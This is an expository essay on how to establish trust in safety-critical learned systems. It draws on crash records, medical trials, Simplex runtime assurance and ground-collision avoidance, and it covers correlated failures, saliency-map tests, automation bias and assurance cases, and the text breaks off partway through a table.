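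In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and regulators opened another investigation. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from the company's model of a human driver, so its accuracy depends on that model.

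Under the working definition of trustworthiness, the record justifies a claim about injury crashes for those versions of the software in those cities. It gives much less support to a claim about the safety of children near school buses. To justify that claim, a company would need to test for that hazard specifically and repeat the tests after each update.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers can test learned systems in randomized trials in medicine, but rarely in road traffic. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, an AI system scored the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

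Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
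| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI procedure would increase the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure stayed within that limit. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes zero difference. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women received a clear result, and an earlier analysis found that the AI procedure reduced radiologists' readings by 44%.

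Random assignment solves the benchmark's problem, since the two groups differed only by chance. The trial also followed women after screening and so counted cancers that screening had not found, a harm that a test set cannot show. But radiologists read every image alongside the AI, so the trial does not support letting the AI clear women on its own. It also tested only one AI system and one make of X-ray machine in one country. A hospital using different equipment or a later version of the software would need evidence that the result still applies.

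Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare errors. If the AI procedure missed a treatable cancer in one woman in 50,000 because of an unusual image feature, the trial would have included about one such case, and nobody could have told it apart from the other 81 interval cancers. In a national programme that screened a million women a year, the procedure would miss 20 such cancers annually, all for the same reason.

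## Safeguards around the learned component

No feasible road test can show that a learned component fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can avoid needing such evidence by designing the rest of the system to keep the whole system safe when the learned component fails. The demanding reliability claims then apply to parts that are simple enough for conventional assurance.

### The Simplex architecture

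The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced for control software. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which applies it to controllers trained by trial and error, describes three parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, proposes each command. Nobody has to verify it.
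- A high-assurance controller keeps the system safe, possibly at the cost of performance. Engineers keep it simple enough to verify.
- A decision module passes on the first controller's commands while they are safe, and otherwise switches to the second.

The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish states in which nothing has gone wrong yet from states in which the backup can still prevent harm. A car half a metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. If a car travels at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, the recoverable states are those where

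v² / (2a) ≤ d

At each step, the decision module calculates the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through; otherwise, the car brakes.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second. It needs 13.8 metres to stop and travels 1.4 metres between decisions. When the obstacle is 16 metres away, the module lets the network hold the car's speed, because the car will still have 14.6 metres to stop at the next decision. Holding the speed again would leave only 13.2 metres, so the module brakes, and the car stops 0.8 metres short of the obstacle.

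As in closed-loop verification, the proof of safety shows that neither a permitted command nor braking can take the car out of the set of recoverable states. Unlike closed-loop verification, it doesn't require analysing the network, because it holds whatever command the network outputs. With Simplex, developers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof, although Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller.

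The proof depends on the model of the car. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car in the example hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Real designs add a buffer for such errors.

For complicated machines, engineers often cannot calculate the recoverable states in advance. The computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the proposed next state and check that it ends in a safe state. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a stricter check for autonomous vehicles. The software calculates the set of positions the vehicle could reach, and switches to the safety controller if this set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's set.

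### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. ASTM International's F3269, the first standard for its use in unmanned aircraft, is based on Simplex. It puts most of the verification burden on the monitor, the decision logic and the backup, as a way to certify aircraft whose main controllers cannot meet existing rules. It also allows several backups, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid no-fly zones. These can conflict, since climbing away from the ground may take an aircraft into a no-fly zone.

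The approach has its best-documented record in fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the path an aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path enters a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots know from training.

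In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

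The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory claims the system can prevent 98% of these. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and neither includes a rate of failures or false alarms. Still, when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without the system.

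The designers worried about false alarms more than the record suggests. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues call critical to the system's acceptance. In a psychological study of the system's development and deployment, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In 1995 researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until an aircraft was within 1.5 seconds of the last moment when it could recover, by which time an alert pilot would have acted.

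Auto GCAS guards against a human pilot's errors, but the monitor works the same way for a neural network's. It has the unusual advantage that terrain does not move, so it needs an accurate map and a good estimate of the aircraft's position, and does not have to recognise anything.

### Recent designs for learned controllers

A practical weakness of the original Simplex is that the backup keeps control for good after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) address this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* with a design that returns control to the neural network and retrains it while the system runs, so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. They tried the design on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

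*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement for a verified backup. In such designs, the backup proposes a complete manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, and a checker examines it before the system relies on it. If the next proposal fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. In a simulated case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

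The learned controller can act freely only in states from which engineers have proved the system can recover. If that set of states is small, the backup will often intervene when the system is in no danger. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for mobile robots by preparing several backups and working out, as the robot drives, which states each can handle in the current situation. The robot stayed safe both when the researchers injected faults and when a network trained to imitate examples was in control.

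A safety filter avoids abrupt switching by changing a command only as much as necessary:

u = the safe command that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖²

A car might then brake earlier and more gently. Hobbs and colleagues say that this removes chatter (rapid jumps between commands), but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a disadvantage of filters. Whether a filter causes chatter may depend on how engineers build it.

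*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends Simplex to controllers that use large pre-trained models. It emphasises that the backup can be less capable than the main controller. For example, a robot that follows spoken instructions through a building can have a backup that only stops it. The paper is largely a research agenda, so it covers what such a design would need more than how well it works.

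All these systems check movement, and most of the published tests assume that every obstacle's position is known. A guard for a car has to get this information from sensors, and one way to make it more reliable is to use two separate channels.

### Shared failures

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 demands, and an accident happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 × 10,000 demands, or once in 100 million. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. With p for the failure probability of one channel, the probability of a joint failure is roughly

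βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million demands |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 million demands |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million demands |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 demands |

If one in ten of the first channel's failures is shared by the second, adding the second channel makes the system ten times as safe rather than 10,000 times. Engineers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to demonstrate the figure in the top row by testing, so they usually have to argue for independence on other grounds.

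Knight and Leveson tested one such argument in the experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The versions were good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

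Their result comes from student programmers working on one problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. But the likely cause is general: some inputs are harder than others, and people working independently make mistakes on the same ones.

Neural networks have even more in common if they learn from the same data. The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues with 50 copies of one network allows a rough estimate of how often such networks fail together. The copies were wrong on 24.1% of ordinary test images. If their errors were independent, two copies would both be wrong on 5.8% of images and would disagree on at least 37%. They actually disagreed on only 16%, so both were wrong on at least 16.1%. When one copy was wrong, the other was wrong too at least two-thirds of the time.

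Models with different designs from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. These tests used text. A camera and a radar should have less in common than two language models because they measure different things, but experiments are needed to show how much less. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diverse channels for autonomous vehicles but warn against assuming that the channels are independent. They want engineers to estimate the correlation from experimental data where possible.

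### Obstacles missing from the list

A monitor in a car can check that a planned path keeps clear of every obstacle on a list, but it cannot detect from the list alone whether anyone is missing. If the list comes from the pedestrian detector and the detector misses someone, the planned path will not account for that person and the monitor will not catch the error.

Suppose the planning software chooses a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and the detector dangerously misses a person once in 10,000 hours. Even a perfect monitor prevents only the planning failures, so it can reduce the total from 11 failures in 10,000 hours to one, but no lower.

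The monitor therefore needs an independent view of the road. If its radar misses only one in 100 of the people the detector misses, dangerous failures fall to one per million hours. The radar has to achieve that rate for those people, not just for people in general, because someone the detector misses, such as a child half hidden behind a van, may be hard for both sensors to detect. If the radar misses one in five of the people the detector misses, there is one dangerous failure per 50,000 hours, however well the radar works on open streets.

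The same problem affects monitors that detect when a system reaches the limits of its operational design domain. The National Academies committee points out that a fog check based on learned computer vision makes its own errors, which can threaten safety. Alarms for unfamiliar images do not solve this problem because they miss many such images.

### Assuring the system or the component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, develop these ideas into a general position. They argue as follows:

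1. Conventional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of how critical components behave.
2. Nobody can have this understanding of a large learned component.
3. Engineers should therefore place as little trust as possible in learned components, and surround them with simpler guards, some of which they can assure conventionally.
4. A guard needs a model of the world to judge whether an action is safe.
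5. In a car and many other systems, learned perception builds this model, so engineers cannot avoid trusting it to some extent.

This "dependability" perspective contrasts with a "trustworthy" one, which tries to assure the learned components themselves. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a driverless car needs something of both because of step 5. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) makes the model of the world the main subject of assurance. Once that model is accurate, engineers can calculate safe behaviour by known methods, but from the dependability perspective nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning. The paper suggests reducing the trust still placed in the learned model by using diverse sensors, layers of defence and very small operating domains, each with perception suited to it.

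Their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), says attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it needs to move the other way. The working definition of trustworthiness fits their view because the system S can be the whole car. A car with a mediocre detector can meet a risk limit if other parts reliably catch the detector's mistakes.

The argument is strongest for planning and control, where Simplex can remove the learned component from the proof. For perception, it is mainly advice on where to spend effort. Step 2 could also weaken if researchers learn to explain or verify large networks, although verification results so far give little reason to expect this soon for a full-size detector.

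### Caution, safe states and end-to-end driving

A guard can make a system too cautious to be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards may intervene crudely or too often. Suppose a car's monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. The car would then make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. If it is in real danger once in 10,000 hours, it would make about 360 unnecessary stops for each necessary one, and any of them could cause a rear-end collision.

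In the Tempe crash, a simple guard that ignored the changing labels and braked for any object in the car's way would have braked too late to stop before hitting the woman. The software placed her partly in the car's way only 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 30 metres from her and needed 42 metres to stop. To stop in time, the guard would have had to predict that she would keep walking. But a guard that makes this prediction about everyone near the edge of a road will brake for many people who are only waiting.

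Some systems also have no safe state to switch to. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle. Even for a car, stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and the Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road while moving to what was meant to be a safe stop. Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready to take it.

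End-to-end driving uses a single network to turn camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands, which leaves engineers fewer places to check. In a conventional design, they can separately inspect the list of detected objects, the predicted movements and the plan. An end-to-end network may not produce an object list, so a guard that checks whether the final path leaves enough room to brake needs its own perception system to find obstacles. The separate system adds cost, but it may also make the guard better, because the guard can't inherit omissions from a shared object list. If developers train both systems on the same recordings, however, the two may still miss the same people.

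## Explanations and human supervision

Even with tests and safeguards, engineers cannot show everything about a learned system that they would need to show before letting lives depend on it. People might fill this gap by judging the explanations the system produces for its outputs, or by watching it work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

### The demand for reasons

Many people feel that a machine that cannot give reasons should not decide matters of life and death. Their argument runs as follows:

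1. Anyone who relies on a system in a matter of life and death needs a justification for doing so.
2. Only the reasons behind the system's output can provide this justification.
3. A deep neural network cannot give those reasons.
4. Nobody should therefore rely on a deep neural network in a matter of life and death.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second fits structural engineering, where an engineer can explain from the loads and the materials why a bridge will stand, but it fits medicine badly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century because it worked, without knowing how. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for half a century for the same reason, and they are still not certain why it steadies patients' moods.

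Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible explanation was false.

The second premise is therefore too strong, since a good trial can justify relying on something nobody can explain. But the comparison with drugs holds only where trials can test a system adequately. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, while a developer may retrain a pedestrian detector several times a year, so an earlier trial may not apply to the current version. A trial can also measure a common benefit far more easily than a failure that happens once in a billion hours. An explanation would be most useful where trials are inadequate, because knowing why a system works gives grounds for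 expecting it to keep working.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) presents a theory of how people can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations they cannot check step by step. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step that supports its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits of time and memory make such checking impossible, as they do for everyone in most scientific computing.

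Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that a person who believes a result because it comes from a reliable simulation is justified in believing it. A simulation is reliable if it tends to produce trustworthy results most of the time, and not just by luck. Since nobody can inspect all the steps, the evidence of reliability has to come from outside the calculation. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

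- Verification checks the program against its mathematical model, and validation checks its results against the world.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that several differently built models have in common.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well the method has done before.
- Expert knowledge helps too, but is weak evidence by itself.

Unlike earlier versions of reliabilism, theirs also requires a justification for each source. Someone who relies on a verification method must have reasons to think it is reliable. They admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

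*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the theory to medical AI, and Durán has since extended it to algorithms in general. But every source of evidence is weaker for a pedestrian detector than for a simulation of something like airflow. There is no mathematical model of a pedestrian to verify the detector against. Agreement between several networks is weak evidence if they learned from the same images, and n trials without a failure support an upper limit of only about 3/n on the failure rate.

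"Most of the time" is also a low standard for a detector connected to the brakes, because one that misses one person in 1,000 meets it easily. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, but they offer no measure of how much reliability each establishes. Their theory gives a good reason to reject the second premise, but engineers still have to work out how much evidence is enough.

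### Rudin's alternative

A third position accepts the demand for reasons and proposes to meet it with interpretable models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for this approach. Developers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that people can follow it, for example by making it a short list of if-then rules. The model then serves as its own explanation, so nobody has to build a second model to explain it.

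Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a learned model with three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

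In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them.

Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. The network was arguably right about the risk under the care patients normally received, and the mistake would have been to use its prediction to decide who needs intensive care. Someone has to notice that difference, and a visible rule about asthma makes it much easier to do so.

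Rudin's case is strongest for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure, whereas a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself. She grants that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, although she thinks developers can add some without losing accuracy. She had never come across a high-stakes task that required a complete black box, but the applications she lists come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. A car maker cannot replace its detector with three rules, but a hospital that wants a sepsis warning based on patient records should take her advice seriously.

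### Saliency maps and their tests

Developers who keep the black box can try to explain it afterwards, which would undermine the third premise. For images, the usual tool is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the output. In its simplest form it is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S the network's score for a label such as "pedestrian". Each entry in the map states how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

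Rudin objects that such a map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the map for classifying a photograph as a husky looks almost the same as the map for classifying the same photograph as a flute. More generally, no separate explanation can be completely faithful to a model, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the network in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

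Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular saliency methods barely depend on the network. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images.

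A map that stays the same through such changes cannot show what the network has learned. The plain gradient and GradCAM methods passed the tests, but guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. In the first test, the maps from the two failing methods hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and involves no training.

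Other methods, including one that multiplies the gradient by the image, gave mixed results. With randomised parameters, that method's map no longer showed which pixels counted for a label and which against, but a bird in the picture was still recognisable. This is partly because black pixels have a value of 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the network has learned. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map even if the network is random.

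*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the finding that guided backpropagation fails the test. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, and networks were trained to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. The outcome depends on the task as well as the method, and nobody knows what the correct map would look like. A map that passes has been shown to respond to the network, but it may still be inaccurate.

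Developers can run the original tests on their own detectors, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) did with several pre-trained ones. Saliency maps that pass are useful for suggesting which parts of an image a detector may rely on. If a map highlights the stripes of a crossing, an engineer can remove the stripes from the image and check whether the detector still finds the person. This tests the detector directly, so the result holds even if the map was misleading.

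Explanations may do harm when someone is deciding whether to accept a particular output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, warns that explanations can increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently help people reject wrong advice and sometimes make them trust it more.

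### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which calculations inside a network produce its behaviour. In one technique, dictionary learning, a program splits the network's internal activity into features, patterns that correspond to concepts. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes. This is better evidence than a saliency map because it tests whether the feature causes the behaviour.

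The National Academies committee expects interpretability to become more important for learned components. As of 2026, interpretability methods can establish that a mechanism is present in a network. For example, if suppressing a feature that responds to crossing stripes makes a detector miss people, engineers have found that the detector uses the stripes as a shortcut, and they can retrain it.

Interpretability methods cannot certify that a model has no undiscovered shortcuts. Dictionary learning only partly identifies a large model's features, and a concept may be spread over many layers. Even if engineers could explain a detector's output on 99.9% of images, at ten images a second 36 images an hour would remain unexplained, and the dangerous cases could be among them.

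A convincing account of a mechanism can be a poor guide to changing it. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced factual knowledge in language models mainly to the middle layers and proposed editing facts there. Hase and colleagues (2023) questioned whether knowing where a fact is stored shows where best to edit it. Even a complete and correct account would not solve the problem of specifying what the system should do.

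### Calibrated trust

A person can supervise a system that cannot justify its outputs, but only if they trust it to the right degree. Lee and See (2004) call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help. Radiologists' societies describe both problems in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calling them automation bias and algorithmic aversion.

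A supervisor has to know when to distrust the system, as well as how much to trust it overall. Rejecting suggestions, like abstention, removes many errors only if the rejected suggestions are mostly wrong. To judge which suggestions to reject, the supervisor needs some evidence besides the system's own output.

### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists can do this. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

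| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how many errors this causes in a hospital.

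Experience may protect better against AI errors in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

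A missing warning can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors. The result still matters for any system that draws boxes around what it finds, because people may look less carefully where there is no box.

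Doctors show similar deference to human experts. In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases.

### Doctors with language models

Language models offer a whole diagnosis instead of a mark on an image. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

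The physicians therefore gained little or nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. The trial did not establish why. They may have asked the wrong questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be disuse. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better model does not help doctors who cannot tell when to follow its suggestions.

Another trial studied misuse among 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The researchers inserted serious errors into the language-model advice for half of one group's cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the group given unaltered advice. Training did not fully protect these physicians from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot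 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when training accompanies the model.

### Loss of skill

Supervisors also need to be able to do the task themselves, and automation may take away the practice they need to stay skilled. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

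The share of these unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients or some other trend over those months could explain part or all of the fall.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

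| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the inexperienced group's patients. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

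The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. Among experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with an interval from 11% to 47%. The Polish doctors also still had AI for other patients and may have come to expect its help, while the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone.

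### The rarer the error, the weaker the supervisor

Supervision faces a paradox: the more rarely a system fails, the worse people become at catching its failures. Someone who has seen a machine be right thousands of times has good reason to trust it, little reason to stay alert, and almost no practice in recognising its mistakes. Suppose the supervisor's performance declines like this:

| The system errs in | The supervisor catches | Errors get through in |
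|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 90% | 1 case in 1,000 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 50% | 1 case in 2,000 |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 5% | 1 case in 10,500 |

The system in the last row makes a hundredth as many errors as the one in the first, but only about ten times fewer reach patients. Better systems still make patients safer, but the paradox is a reason not to rely on the supervisor. An engineer who measured the 90% with the first system and assumed it for the last would claim one error in 100,000 cases, when the true rate is nearly ten times higher.

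The numbers in the table are invented. The real decline is hard to measure because researchers need enough errors to count, so they make errors common in their experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas the MASAI screening trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women. If the paradox holds, radiologists catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in such experiments. But they may also take more care with real patients.

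Drivers who monitor partial automation have a harder job than radiologists, because the scene keeps changing while they monitor it. At 50 km/h, a driver who looks away for two seconds covers 28 metres, more than the 21 metres the car needs to stop on a dry road. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was there only to supervise the car, and her phone distracted her. One accident cannot show how often this happens, but a company cannot treat the person in the driving seat as an independent safeguard if the car's good record leads that person to stop watching.

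### Designs that help

AI has helped most where people can check its output quickly. In a randomized trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, software that marked possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% in 1,058 patients. A doctor can check such a mark by looking at the spot, and radiologists in the MASAI trial could check marks the same way.

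Sánchez suggests that these systems have helped more than language models because their output is easier to check, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

A hospital can also have doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This should keep the two judgements more independent, and it leaves a record of disagreements to review. Sánchez recommends the practice and proposes that hospitals study two warning signs: how often doctors overrule the AI and how well they do without it. Neither is yet proven as a measure of safety.

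Another option is to stop depending on a human supervisor. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a system that screens for eye disease without a specialist's review detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These figures measure the system alone, so they don't depend on assumptions about how a tired reviewer would perform. Designers can also reverse the roles, as in the F-16, where the pilot flies and an automatic system monitors for rare fatal mistakes. This avoids the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, but the software must still recognise the danger.

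Even an attentive supervisor can miss some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it, and its poor performance went unrecognised in routine use. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell from any single missed case how often it failed. A hospital can find that out only by comparing the model's alerts with what happened to all its patients.

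## The assurance case

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It combines whatever test results, proofs, safeguards and trained supervisors the developer has, each of which supports part of that claim. Engineers write assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and air traffic control, and some newer standards, such as UL 4600 for automated vehicles, require one.

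Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to include an argument explaining how design, checks and tests combine to make a system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A case has these elements:

- A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false.
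- Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as a test report.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- An assumption is a claim that a step in the argument relies on, for instance that the list of hazards is complete. It needs support of its own.
- A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

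### A small case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a manufacturer claims that, in daylight on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, missed pedestrians lead to no more than one injury per 100 million kilometres. The car has a camera-based detector and a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own. The case needs five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
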